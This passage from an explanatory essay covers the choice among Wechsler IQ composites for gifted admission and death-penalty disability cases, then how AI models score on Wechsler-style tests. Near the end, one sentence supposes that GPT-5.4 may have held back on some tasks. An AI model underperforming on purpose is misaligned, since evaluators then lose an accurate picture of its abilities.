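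How far the results would carry over depends on how many abilities an outcome draws on. In the made-up population, if achievement depended equally on both abilities, the gap between them would not improve the forecast for anyone, however uneven their profile. School subjects such as reading and mathematics come fairly close to this, because they draw on several abilities and a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. The indexes' joint contributions are larger for fluency and writing, which suggests that some school tasks depend less evenly on the different abilities.

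A narrow task would shift it further. Suppose that processing speed is the only ability that affects performance in a data-entry job, and that its weight is 0.6. An applicant with an FSIQ of 100 and a processing speed score of 70 would be expected to perform at 82 on the same scale, while the FSIQ alone would predict 100. An employer who tested many applicants might see a respectable correlation between IQ and performance and never notice this error, because most applicants' processing speed is much closer to their FSIQ.

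## Choosing a substitute score when a cut-off decides the outcome

A psychologist's report can list many scores, but a gifted programme that admits children with IQs of 130 or above, or a court that asks whether a man's IQ is about 70, wants one number to compare with the cut-off. If the examiner has set the full-scale IQ (FSIQ) aside, another composite usually takes its place. Most substitutes are about as reliable as the FSIQ. The difficulty is usually that there are several of them, they disagree most for people with uneven profiles, and the examiner can often see every result before choosing.

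### The composites on offer

The ten primary subtests of the WISC-V yield three composites besides the FSIQ and the five index scores. The General Ability Index (GAI) uses the five FSIQ subtests that measure verbal comprehension, visual spatial ability and fluid reasoning. The Cognitive Proficiency Index covers the two abilities the GAI leaves out, working memory and processing speed. The Nonverbal Index leaves out verbal comprehension. Examiners who give four more subtests can also calculate three expanded composites. *國小身心障礙及社經文化地位不利資優學生鑑定評量項目調整之研究* (陳, 王 and colleagues, 2023), a study of how Taiwanese primary schools identify gifted pupils, provides norms for these three, calculated from the 1,034 children in Taiwan's WISC-V norm group.

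| Score | Subtests | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale IQ | 7: two verbal, one visual spatial, two fluid reasoning, one working memory, one processing speed | .96 |
| General Ability Index | 5: two verbal, one visual spatial, two fluid reasoning | .95 |
| Cognitive Proficiency Index | 4: two working memory, two processing speed | about .93 |
| Nonverbal Index | 6: two visual spatial, two fluid reasoning, one working memory, one processing speed | about .96 |
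| Verbal (Expanded Crystallized) Index | 4 verbal | .96 |
| Expanded Fluid Index | 4 fluid reasoning | .94 |
| Expanded General Ability Index | 8: four verbal, one visual spatial, three fluid reasoning | .97 |
| Verbal comprehension or fluid reasoning index | 2 | .92 |

Replacing the FSIQ with the GAI widens the margin of error only from about 5.9 points either way to about 6.6, while a single index has a margin of about 8. The figures come from Taiwanese data and cover a single sitting, so they leave out day-to-day change. Those for the Cognitive Proficiency and Nonverbal Indexes are estimates from the usual formula, assuming that the subtests or indexes correlate at 0.5 and have typical reliabilities.

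Some reasons for using a substitute score are known before the child is tested, so the composite can be chosen without seeing any scores. A pupil who has just begun to learn English will do badly on Vocabulary whatever her ability, so the Nonverbal Index is a sensible choice, although she still has to understand the instructions. 陳 and colleagues cite a small comparison from the American test manual in which 16 such children had a clearly lower FSIQ than matched classmates but a similar Nonverbal Index. For a child with poor eyesight or poor hand control, the expanded verbal composite makes sense for the same reason.

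### One child, six totals

Suppose a nine-year-old gets scaled scores of 16 and 16 on the verbal subtests, 14 and 12 on the visual spatial ones, 14 and 13 on fluid reasoning, 11 and 11 on working memory, and 9 and 8 on processing speed. With the composite formula from the first section, and subtests that correlate at 0.5, her results are:

| Score | Subtests that count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale IQ | 16, 16, 14, 14, 13, 11, 9 | 122 |
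| General Ability Index | 16, 16, 14, 14, 13 | 130 |
| Nonverbal Index | 14, 12, 14, 13, 11, 9 | 114 |
| Cognitive Proficiency Index | 11, 11, 9, 8 | 98 |
| Verbal comprehension index | 16, 16 | 135 |
| Processing speed index | 9, 8 | 91 |

A programme with a cut-off of 130 would admit her on the GAI but not on the FSIQ. The FSIQ is eight points lower because it includes Digit Span (11) and Coding (9), on which she is close to average, and the GAI leaves them out. She is very good at reasoning and has no disability that the FSIQ hides.

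Suppose the girl's subtest scores were reversed around the average of 10 and belonged to someone whom a clinic is assessing for intellectual disability. This person's FSIQ would be 78 and their GAI 70, so replacing the FSIQ with the GAI would move them from well above the usual cut-off to exactly on it. For someone whose weak areas are memory and speed, the same replacement would raise the score, and they could lose the diagnosis. Reporting the GAI and the Cognitive Proficiency Index together, 130 and 98 for the girl, keeps all the information, but a school with one cut-off still has to choose which score to use.

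The FSIQ isn't neutral either, because its mix of subtests is also a choice, and the publisher has changed it. Working memory and processing speed made up two of the ten subtests in the WISC-III's FSIQ, four of ten in the WISC-IV's and two of seven in the WISC-V's. A child with scaled scores of 19 on every reasoning subtest and 7 on the rest would have an FSIQ of 144 on the WISC-III but 128 on the WISC-IV. An American psychologist recalls a boy with ADHD whose score dropped from 145 to 115 between the two editions, after which his school removed him from its gifted services. The new weights could explain about half of a drop that size.

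### How often general scores disagree

For most people the choice matters little. The GAI and the FSIQ share five subtests, and 陳 and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.98 between them on Taiwan's WISC-III. With a correlation this high, the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so a gap of eight, like the girl's, would occur in about 1% of an ordinary sample. Composites that share less content differ more. The expanded verbal composite correlates at 0.83 with the FSIQ, which implies a gap of 10 points or more for a quarter of children.

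Grieder, Bünger and colleagues (2021), in *Limited Internal Comparability of General Intelligence Composites*, examined this with real scores. They used the German-language norm samples of three batteries other than the Wechsler scales, each of which has more than one score for general intelligence, usually a full version and a quick one. The Intelligence and Development Scales–2 (1,622 people) has totals from 14, 7 and 2 subtests, the Stanford-Binet (1,829) from 10 and 2, and the Reynolds Intellectual Assessment Scales (2,109) from 4 and 2. Each person's totals came from one session, so changes of mood or examiner could explain little of any disagreement between them.

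Short and full scores agreed well across whole groups. For individuals, agreement was often unsatisfactory, and it was worst near the top and bottom of the scale, where the cut-offs are. This is probably partly because of regression to the mean. If the two scores correlate at 0.85, people who score 70 on the full test will average about 74.5 on the short one, while people who score near 100 will average about the same on both. The size of the disagreement was also related to age.

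Among people whose totals differed a lot, the totals also related differently to school grades and often predicted them less well. By contrast, most of the studies in the previous section found that scatter did little harm to prediction. However, the subsamples with grades were much smaller (414, 249 and 64 people), and most of the comparisons were between a full battery and two subtests. A two-subtest score is a far rougher measure than the GAI, so these results show how far general scores can diverge, but they overstate the likely gap between the GAI and the FSIQ.

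Grieder and colleagues also advise examiners to base margins of error on retest correlations, or on internal consistency for the person's own age and IQ range, rather than on a battery's overall internal consistency. A reliability of .96 gives a 95% margin of about 6 points either way, while a retest correlation of .90 gives about 9. With the wider margin, a score of 122 is hard to distinguish from a cut-off of 130, which weakens the case for searching the composites for one that meets the cut-off.

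### Choosing after seeing the scores

An examiner who calculates several composites and keeps the highest will report higher scores on average, even if nobody's ability has changed. Each composite has a mean of 100 in the norm group, but the mean of the highest of several is above 100. The GAI is higher than the FSIQ when a person did worse on the parts it leaves out, so using the GAI whenever it is higher drops only people's weaker results.

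The size of the effect depends on how many scores are in play and how closely they correlate. 陳 and colleagues report five correlations among six WISC-V composites, from 0.66 to 0.96, with an average of 0.85. If all six correlate at 0.85, and the five index scores at 0.5, the results for an ordinary population are:

| Score that counts | Average | Share of children at 130 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale IQ | 100 | 2.3% |
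| Higher of the full-scale IQ and the GAI | 101 | 2.7% |
| Highest of six composites | 107 | 5.7% |
| Highest of the five index scores | 112 | 8% |

Accepting the General Ability Index (GAI) as an alternative to the full-scale IQ hardly changes how many children qualify, but accepting the highest of six composites more than doubles the number. To keep the share who qualify at 2.3%, a school that accepts the highest of six would have to raise its cut-off from 130 to about 136.

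Some of the gain from using a child's highest index reflects real strengths, and the rest is luck. If her five abilities are exactly equal and each index has a reliability of .90, her highest index will still overstate her ability by 5.5 points on average, because it is the one with the most favourable error. It would probably be lower on a retest. In the same way, using the lowest of several scores to establish a disability tends to understate ability.

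Examiners can avoid this problem by fixing the composite in advance, or by following a rule that states which score to substitute and for what reason, such as limited English. An examiner who sees an unexpected profile and then finds a reason to use the GAI may well be right about the child, but the score no longer means what the norm table implies.

### Gifted programmes

In 2018 the American National Association for Gifted Children (NAGC) recommended in *Use of the WISC-V for Gifted and Twice Exceptional Identification* that schools stop requiring the FSIQ and accept any one of six scores: the FSIQ, the GAI, the Nonverbal Index or one of the three expanded composites. "Twice exceptional" children are gifted and also have a disability, and an average can hide both. NAGC treats the test as one part of a wider process, and it repeated this position in *Identifying and Serving Gifted Children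 Who Are Twice Exceptional* (2026).

The evidence for the new guidelines was a study of 390 gifted children from seven American sites. In *Important News for Gifted Children tested on the WISC-V*, Gilman, one of the psychologists involved, describes parents who asked her to test their daughter under the guidelines because they thought the new scoring might help. Her brother's examiner had not used it. Gilman was impressed by the parents' initiative. Their reasoning was sound, since six chances to qualify are better than one, and it shows that families who learn of a flexible rule may ask for it. A brother and sister with the same abilities could then get different results because their examiners counted different scores.

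The children in the study averaged 132 for verbal comprehension, about 120 for visual spatial ability and fluid reasoning, 115 for working memory and 106 for processing speed. Their average FSIQ was 127. For 73% of them, two index scores were at least 23 points apart, and the researchers treated those children's FSIQs as uninterpretable. Flanagan and Alfonso's 2017 guide had abandoned this limit, and by the earlier calculation about 54% of ordinary children exceed it. The study's design also favoured uneven profiles. Parents had sought the testing, often after a school had refused a place, and the study included any child at or above the 90th percentile on at least one of the six composites.

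The average GAI was 129, only two points above the average FSIQ. So the choice of score makes a moderate difference to the typical child in such a clinic and a much larger one to a few. One child in the study scored 150 on verbal comprehension and 66 on processing speed, with an FSIQ of 117. That FSIQ seems a poor basis for deciding whether the child belongs in an advanced literature class. But the study did not follow the children into their programmes, so it can't show whether those who qualify on a partial composite do as well there as those who qualify on the FSIQ.

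陳 and colleagues measured how the American rule would affect admissions. Their sample was 162 Taipei pupils aged 6 to 8 who had passed a group intelligence test, including 51 with disabilities and 28 from disadvantaged or minority backgrounds. Taiwan's cut-off is the 97th percentile, an FSIQ of 128.

| Pupils | FSIQ of at least 128 | Any of six scores at least 128 |
|---|---|---|
| General group (83) | 54% | 77% |
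| With disabilities (51) | 51% | 73% |
| Disadvantaged or minority (28) | 39% | 61% |
| All (162) | 51% | 73% |

The any-of-six rule let in 36 more pupils. Each group gained about 22 or 23 percentage points, so the gap between the groups stayed about as wide as before. The gain came from letting each child use their highest score, not from any single composite. The average GAI was only one to three points above the average FSIQ in each group, and the expanded verbal composite, which was the highest of the six in the American study, was the lowest for nearly half of the Taipei pupils.

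陳 and colleagues also tried a two-step rule, under which a pupil who missed 128 on the FSIQ could use the other composites only if the pupil's index scores were unusually far apart. With the limit set at 35 points, a range that 15% of Taiwanese children reach, 100 pupils qualified instead of 118. Half of the 36 pupils who had qualified only through another composite therefore did not have unusually uneven scores. Twelve of them had a range below 25 points, which is less than the average for Taiwanese children, and had qualified simply because they had six chances to do so.

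陳 and colleagues think the 35-point version is worth considering, and it is better than an open choice because it limits extra attempts to the children who are the reason for allowing them. They also suggest that busy schools could start with the ten primary subtests and give the other four only to pupils who have not yet passed on any score. This saves time and leads to the same admissions as testing everyone in full, but it makes plain that under the any-of-six rule, testing continues until the child passes or no composites are left.

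NAGC also recommends accepting a score that falls within the confidence interval of the required one. If the requirement is 130 and the interval runs six points either way, 124 is enough. If children can qualify on any of six composites, this would let in about 12% of an ordinary population, compared with 2.3% for an FSIQ of 130. That may suit a district with places for 12%, but a district with places for 2% will need another way to choose among the children who qualify, and the test will have played only a small part in the selection.

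A better way to use partial composites is to match them to the class the child would join. NAGC suggests a quantitative composite of two subtests as a sign of mathematical talent. A school could require the expanded verbal score for advanced language classes and a quantitative score for advanced mathematics, and announce both rules before testing. A child would then have one attempt for each programme, on abilities that the programme demands. The Ohio Department of Education's *Assessments Approved for Gifted Identification and Prescreening* for 2024–25 lists five WISC-V composites separately, so a district there can pick the one that fits the programme. If it picks after testing, the child in effect gets several attempts instead of one.

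### Intellectual disability

A diagnosis of intellectual disability requires serious difficulties with everyday functioning that began in childhood or adolescence, as well as a low IQ. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's 2013 diagnostic manual, cautions that highly discrepant subtest scores "may make an overall IQ invalid", but doesn't specify how large the gap must be. Its 2022 revision, the DSM-5-TR, calls IQ scores "insufficient" as the sole criterion. A clinician who doubts the full-scale IQ of someone with uneven scores can therefore examine the person's everyday functioning more closely, and has less need for a replacement composite than a gifted programme that admits on a score.

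In 2002 the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability and left the states to work out how to identify them. Florida required an IQ of 70 or below before a prisoner could present any other evidence. Hall, the prisoner in *Hall v. Florida* (2014), had seven valid scores between 71 and 80. The Court struck the rule down because it treated the score as conclusive, which experts do not, and ignored the margin of error. The Court held that Hall must be allowed to present evidence of how he functioned.

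The Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) raised the question of how to combine several IQ scores. Joseph Smith was on death row in Alabama for a 1997 murder. According to WHEE's *Supreme Court narrowly spares ‘intellectually disabled’ murderer from execution*, he scored 75 in 1979 and 74 in 1982, as a schoolboy, and 72 in 1998, the year of his conviction. He then scored 78 in 2014 and 74 in 2017.

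These differences are between tests, not scatter within one test. A person with a perfectly flat profile can still get five different FSIQs from five sittings, because of measurement error and because the tests differ. Smith's scores are unusually consistent. *Accounting for Intraindividual Profiles in the Wechsler Intelligence Scales Improves the Prediction* reports a correlation of 0.89 between the FSIQs of the WISC-IV and WISC-V. If Smith's tests agreed that closely, five scores from one person would typically span about 12 points, and his span 6.

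Alabama told the court that judges must consider the cumulative effect of the scores and offered several ways to do it. Most give nearly the same result. The median is 74 and the average is 74.6. The composite formula, using a correlation of 0.89, gives 73, with a 95% range of about 69 to 78. The highest score is 78.

The highest score should not be used as the substitute. Suppose a man's true IQ is exactly 70 and he takes five tests with independent errors of this size. He has a one in 32 chance of scoring 70 or below on all five, and his highest score will average about 76. The more often the state tests him, the less likely he is to qualify. Using the lowest score would wrongly qualify people whose true IQ is above the cut-off. Someone with a true IQ of 75 would have a 57% chance of scoring 70 or below at least once in five tests.

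Justice Sonia Sotomayor writes in a concurring opinion that the main dissent treats a person's higher scores as more indicative than the lower ones. In response, she quotes a brief from the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD), the professional body for the field. The AAIDD argues that when several scores lie close to the cut-off, the true score may be lower than any of them because of regression to the mean. That explanation is doubtful, since ordinary regression would put Smith's true score slightly closer to 100. The claim still has some support, because scoring about 75 on five tests is rarer than scoring 75 on one, so a composite of the five would be below 75. Smith's composite, though, is only about one point below the average of his scores, which is too small a difference to settle anything.

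The AAIDD's broader position is easier to defend. It holds that no single method for combining scores is mandatory, and that clinicians have to judge how valid each score is and how well it fits with the other scores and the rest of the evidence. The court had made the related point in *Hall* that repeated testing will produce similar wrong scores if the test is flawed or examiners keep giving it in the same flawed way. The range of 69 to 78 is calculated as if the errors were independent, so it is probably too narrow.

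The state's expert, Dr King, also raised the scatter within one test. He had given the 2017 test on which Smith scored 74, with a range of 70 to 79. He told the court that the score did not reflect Smith's true functioning, which he placed in the low average range, and that the scatter among the subtests pointed to a learning disability instead. Gifted advocates likewise argue that weak parts drag a total below the child's real ability, but here the argument would have helped the state to execute Smith. The research on uneven profiles gives the argument little support, and placing his general level above the whole range of 70 to 79 would need separate evidence.

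King also relied on his impressions of Smith in conversation and on all the test results. The trial judge still thought the case was close and considered how Smith had lived. According to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama’s bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability* (2026), at the time of the crime Smith did mathematics at kindergarten level, spelled at third-grade level and read at fourth-grade level. The judge concluded that he was intellectually disabled, and the federal appeals court agreed.

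On 21 May 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss Alabama's appeal "as improvidently granted", meaning that it should not have taken the case. Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett joined the three liberals in the majority. The dismissal leaves the ruling in Smith's favour in place and sets no rule for anyone else. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* notes that the court still has not resolved how states may treat scores from several tests.

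Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, accused the majority of avoiding its duty to give lower courts workable rules. Sotomayor answered that the case was poorly suited to setting them. Both sides agreed that the Constitution prescribes no formula, and none of the three experts at trial had combined Smith's scores by any method Alabama later proposed. As far as she could tell, no state legislature, state court or federal appeals court had ever required judges to combine scores.

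## What happens when AI models take the Wechsler tests

Gifted programmes and courts argue over which Wechsler score to use for a person. With an AI system, the norms themselves are a problem, because they describe people of a certain age who took the test face to face with an examiner. An AI system has no age and usually gets the questions in a different form. Recent models have tended to score very high on tasks with words and digits and very low on tasks with pictures.

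### ConceptNet and the four-year-olds

In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) tested ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts contributed by web users, on the verbal part of a Wechsler test for children aged 4 to 7. Each database entry links two ideas, as in "a fawn is a deer." The researchers wrote short programs that turned each question into a database search, and Ohlsson, a psychologist, scored the answers by the test's rules.

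Compared with children who had just turned four, ConceptNet had scaled scores of 13 on Vocabulary and Similarities, 10 on Information, and 7 on Comprehension and Word Reasoning. The standard combination of three subtests gave a verbal IQ of 100, the average. An early report on the work in 2013 was titled *Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System*. But in the full paper, Ohlsson and colleagues write that the large differences between subtests, along with common sense, strongly suggest that the result does not show ConceptNet to have the verbal abilities of a four-year-old.

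The differences between subtests are weak evidence on their own. If five subtests correlate at 0.5, about 27% of children have a gap of at least 6 points between their highest and lowest scores. Verbal subtests tend to correlate more closely, but even at 0.65 about 12% of children would have such a gap. The system's wrong answers are better evidence. One practice question gave three clues: the males of this animal have manes, it lives in Africa, and it is a big yellowish-brown cat. ConceptNet's five best answers were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. A four-year-old might well say "tiger" but would be unlikely to say "farm".

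ConceptNet's verbal IQ also depended heavily on the researchers' choices. The same performance gave a verbal IQ of 100 using the norms for four-year-olds, 88 using those for five-year-olds and 72 using those for seven-year-olds. The test lets examiners choose, within limits, which three of the five subtests to count. Depending on that choice, ConceptNet scored at the 21st, 50th or 79th percentile for four-year-olds, equivalent to verbal IQs of about 88, 100 and 112. A software update that added about 5% more concepts cut its Similarities score from 19 to 13, a drop of two standard deviations.

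### GPT-4o and other models on the adult test

Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave parts of the WAIS-IV to ten language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six of which could also process images. The models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the study used the real test items and followed the manual fairly closely.

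The researchers turned each item into a prompt, with the manual's instructions and example. One of two clinical psychologists scored each answer, and both reviewed the ambiguous ones. They converted the results using the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

Block Design requires people to arrange real cubes, so the researchers replaced it with Figure Weights, a permitted substitute in which people choose the shapes that balance a scale. They saw no way to give the processing speed subtests, such as copying symbols within a time limit, without departing from the procedure used to establish the norms. Without a processing speed score, they could not calculate a full-scale IQ for any model.

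These are the results for the six models that could process images:

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning | Verbal minus perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 | 83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 | 64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 52 | 89 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 50 | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 | 64 |

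The scale for these indexes runs from 50 to 150, so GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had the largest measurable gap between working memory and perceptual reasoning, and their true gaps may be larger. Even the best perceptual reasoning score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 81, combines widely scattered results, with an average 10 on Figure Weights and a 2 on Visual Puzzles, where people pick the pieces that make up a shape.

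Galatzer-Levy and colleagues then tested the gaps as a clinician would. A difference between verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning had to reach 8.32 points to be statistically significant, and the smallest gap among the six models was 64 points. For each model, the base rate, meaning the share of the test's normative sample with a gap at least as large, was 0.2%.

The critical value is based on how consistently people perform. The study did not estimate how much a model's scores would change from one sitting to the next, and they may change a lot. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave ten newer models three neuropsychological tests. On an easy version of a memory test with images, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 out of 1 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. This variation doesn't undermine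 the main finding of 2024, because every verbal-perceptual gap would still be significant if the critical value were seven times as large. But it does matter for small gaps. GPT-4o's working memory score was 9 points above its verbal score, which is significant by the human standard, but a second sitting might have reversed the order.

The base rate is also less informative than it seems. It is 0.2% for both a 64-point gap and an 89-point gap, presumably because 64 is beyond the end of the table. In a norm group of about 2,200 people, 0.2% is four or five people, so the table can establish only that gaps this large are very rare among people.

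### Adding up GPT-4o's scores anyway

The three scores available for GPT-4o can still be combined arithmetically. Their z-scores are +2.73, +3.33 and −2.80, which sum to 3.27. With an average correlation of 0.5, the earlier composite formula divides this sum by √6, or 2.45, to give 1.33, which corresponds to a composite score of 120.

A person who scored 116 on all three indexes would get the same total and would be somewhat above average in all three areas. For GPT-4o, 116 is 25 points too low for verbal comprehension, 34 points too low for working memory, and 58 points too high for perceptual reasoning.

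The total also leaves out processing speed. If GPT-4o scored 50 on processing speed, the total of the four indexes would be 100, which is average for people. If it scored 150, the total would be 131, which is in the top 2%. Either score is defensible, because a language model can't copy symbols with a pencil but can produce text much faster than a person can write. The total therefore depends on how GPT-4o's speed is measured.

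The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a whole profile is, separates GPT-4o from the person with three scores of 116:

D² = 1.33² + 22.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8 + 45.7 = 47.5

The overall level contributes 1.8 to the D² of 47.5, and unevenness contributes the other 45.7. The average D² for three indexes is 3. The person with even scores has a D² of about 1.7, and more than 60% of people have a more unusual profile than that. If scores were perfectly normally distributed, fewer than one person in three billion would have a D² of 47.5 or more.

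That last figure is unreliable. The normal distribution usually describes the middle of a norm group well, but a sample of 2,200 people can't show whether it holds for profiles that occur once in a million people, let alone once in a billion. It also doesn't account for extreme profiles caused by illness and injury. A retired professor who has lost most of her sight might have excellent verbal and memory scores but do as badly as GPT-4o on the picture tasks, and there are certainly more than two or three such people in the world.

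A sensible examiner would leave out the picture tasks and note the reason, rather than conclude that the professor reasons badly. GPT-4o's perceptual index score of 58 raises the same issue, because the score alone doesn't show whether the model reasons poorly about patterns or fails to make out what is in the image.

### Digits that stay in view

The working memory scores, by contrast, are probably too high. In Digit Span, an examiner reads out a string of digits once, and the person has to repeat them from memory. A language model gets the digits as text that is still part of its input when it answers, as if the person could read them off a card. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that access to the full context gave the models an advantage on some subtests.

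*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) extends this objection to other memory tests for language models. The information needed for the answer stays in the input, so these tests measure the context window (the text a model can process at once) rather than working memory.

Digit-span results for longer strings support the objection. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), all the models tested repeated strings of up to 50 digits almost perfectly, whereas people manage about seven on average. In reverse order, most models managed only 11 to 20 digits, against about five for people. The digits were in view both times, so repeating them shows little more than that a model can copy, while reversing them shows how well it can rearrange information. Gemini Nano, a small model in the 2024 study, had scaled scores of 18 for digits forwards and 4 for digits backwards.

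Haznitrama and colleagues measured how much people gain from the same kind of help. In one of their tests, the examinee opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. A person normally has to remember which boxes are already open or used up, but the models received a list of all their earlier moves. Eleven people averaged 0.900 out of 1 without such a list and 0.981 with it. The sample is small, but the improvement is expected. Comparing a model that has the list with people who don't will therefore overrate the model's memory.

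Even with the whole history listed in their input, several models scored close to zero on the harder version with images. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the images came with a text description that contained no new information. People mostly found it hard to remember where they had looked, while the models had trouble using what was already in their input, especially when it was in a picture.

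Changing the format of a task can also make it easier for models and harder for people. On pattern puzzles similar to Matrix Reasoning, people got about 81% right in an earlier study that used images. When Haznitrama and colleagues rewrote the puzzles as strings of characters, the nine people who tried them got about 43% right. The models did better with text than with images. The norms for a picture puzzle are therefore a poor guide to how well a model has done on a text version of it.

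Some adaptations put the models at a disadvantage. In the 2024 study, the researchers left words such as "Listen" in the prompts, and a few models replied that they were text-based and could not hear. The researchers also gave no further instructions when a model misunderstood the task. On the other hand, a model would have an advantage if its training data included the test questions, but outsiders can't check this because companies keep that data secret.

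One remedy is to give people the same written record the model has and collect new norms, but then Digit Span would no longer measure memory in people either. The other is to hide the digits from the model before it answers, but a 2026 experiment with GPT-5.4 found that this is harder than it sounds.

### Harder tasks for newer Gemini models

When several models score 150 on one index and 50 on another, the test has run out of room at both ends. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, therefore wrote nine new subtests modelled on those of the WAIS-IV, with 428 items in total. The longest digit strings have 1,600 digits, where the WAIS-IV stops at nine. They gave the new test to six Gemini models, the oldest from the 1.5 generation. (It also reprints the 2024 scores, with one inconsistency. The 2024 paper gives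 perceptual scores of 52 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 50 for Claude 3 Opus, and the 2026 paper gives them the other way round. The 2024 version is probably right, because Gemini did better on the subtests and because the gaps of 89 and 88 points only fit that version.)

The averages and spreads in this table come from the accuracy figures for the nine subtests:

| Model | Average accuracy | Lowest subtest | Highest subtest | Spread in points |
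|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52% | 29% | 96% | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 28% | 97% | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 53% | 98% | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 62% | 100% | 38 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 93% | 69% | 100% | 31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 80% | 100% | 20 |

The profile seems to have become much more even, but this is partly a ceiling effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro got every item right on all four working memory subtests, so those scores could not rise further while the weaker ones caught up. The new test has a ceiling too, and Galatzer-Levy and colleagues concede that it probably won't detect progress in future models. The working memory tasks also favored the models by showing the whole string and four possible answers, so a model only had to pick the right one with the original still in view.

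By error rate, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model, is at least as uneven as Gemini 1.5 Flash, the oldest, though it performs at a much higher level. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 71% of items wrong on its worst subtest and 4% on its best, an error rate about 16 times as high. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 20% wrong on Anomaly Detection, its worst subtest, and missed one of the 184 vocabulary items, so its error rate on Anomaly Detection was about 38 times as high. A single vocabulary error is a shaky basis for a ratio, but with two errors the ratio would still be 19.

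Two of the study's subtests also help show whether poor perceptual scores reflect poor reasoning or poor vision. Both pose the same kind of algebra problem about balancing scales, one in words and the other in pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62% of the problems in words and 28% of those in pictures. Much of its difficulty therefore came from the pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97% of both.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues interpret the slower start with pictures as a sign of an architectural bias towards language, which they suggest larger models and more computing power may not overcome. Their latest figures weaken that argument. From the oldest model to the newest, accuracy rose by 67 points on the picture version and 51 on the text version, although the picture version started lower and had more room to improve. Results on Anomaly Detection, in which the model must identify what is missing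 from a picture, support their argument better. Accuracy was 53% for both Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash, but rose to 80% for 3.1 Pro, so their description of this kind of ability as "largely stagnant" no longer fits.

Scores on the new Artificial Intelligence Quotient Benchmark are percentages of correct answers, not IQs in the Wechsler sense. The study has no human norm group, so an accuracy of 95% could be above or below a typical adult's on the same items.

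### A full-scale IQ for GPT-5.4

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, did calculate a full-scale IQ. They wanted to know whether an AI tutor can adjust its thinking to a child's age, so they built ten web-based tasks modelled on the subtests of the WISC-IV. AI agents, which here means language models that operate a web browser by clicking and typing, took the tasks after instructions that gave them an age of 7, 10, 13 or 16. The researchers then converted the results with norms for that age. Here are GPT-5.4's results, with the published z-scores turned into index scores:

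| Age | Share of all points earned | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning | Processing speed | Full-scale IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 53% | 180 | 180 | 70 | 79 | 131 |
| 10 | 49% | 174 | 180 | 56 | 65 | 120 |
| 13 | 46% | 144 | 171 | 52 | 52 | 102 |
| 16 | 52% | 137 | 167 | 52 | 68 | 103 |

Scored against the norms for 16-year-olds, GPT-5.4 has a full-scale IQ of 103, about that of an average teenager, but its index scores range from 52 to 167. A teenager with the same IQ is unlikely to have a profile anything like this.

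The full-scale IQ also depends on the age used for scoring, as it did for ConceptNet. GPT-5.4 earned about half the available points at every age, but its IQ fell from 131 to about 102 as the age rose, because older children do better on the tasks. Telling it to be seven did not make it perform like a seven-year-old. In principle, it could also have held back on some tasks, so these scores may not reflect its best performance.

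For the digit tasks, Shen and colleagues showed the sequences on separate pages so that the agent could not look back at them. GPT-5.4 still got full marks at every age. The researchers attribute this to the context window, which suggests that what an agent reads on one page stays in its input on the next, whereas a person would have to remember it.

The processing speed scores are no easier to interpret. In the symbol-copying task, the score is the number of correct entries within a time limit, and the agent has to process the page and operate the browser for each entry. A slow connection to the company's servers would probably lower the score, and a poorly designed web page might too, though neither has much to do with how fast the model can match symbols.

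The norms are the most serious weakness. Shen and colleagues wrote their own items because the real ones are protected, but they converted the scores with norm tables for the publisher's test. Twenty points on a new vocabulary list cannot be treated as equivalent to 20 points on the original unless someone has shown that the two are equally hard. The IQ of 103 could therefore be too high or too low by an unknown amount, though differences in item difficulty are unlikely to explain a 115-point gap between index scores.

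The test procedure seems to have affected some results. Gemini 3.1 Pro's verbal comprehension score was 104 at age 7, 167 at age 10, 133 at age 13 and 106 at age 16. Its vocabulary accuracy went from 12% to 79%, then 75%, then 24%, though a model's knowledge of words doesn't change like that. One possible cause is the rule that ends a subtest after a run of wrong answers, since a few early misunderstandings would then keep the agent from reaching the later items. The study gives no margins of error, so it is unclear how much of this variation would recur if the agent took the test again.

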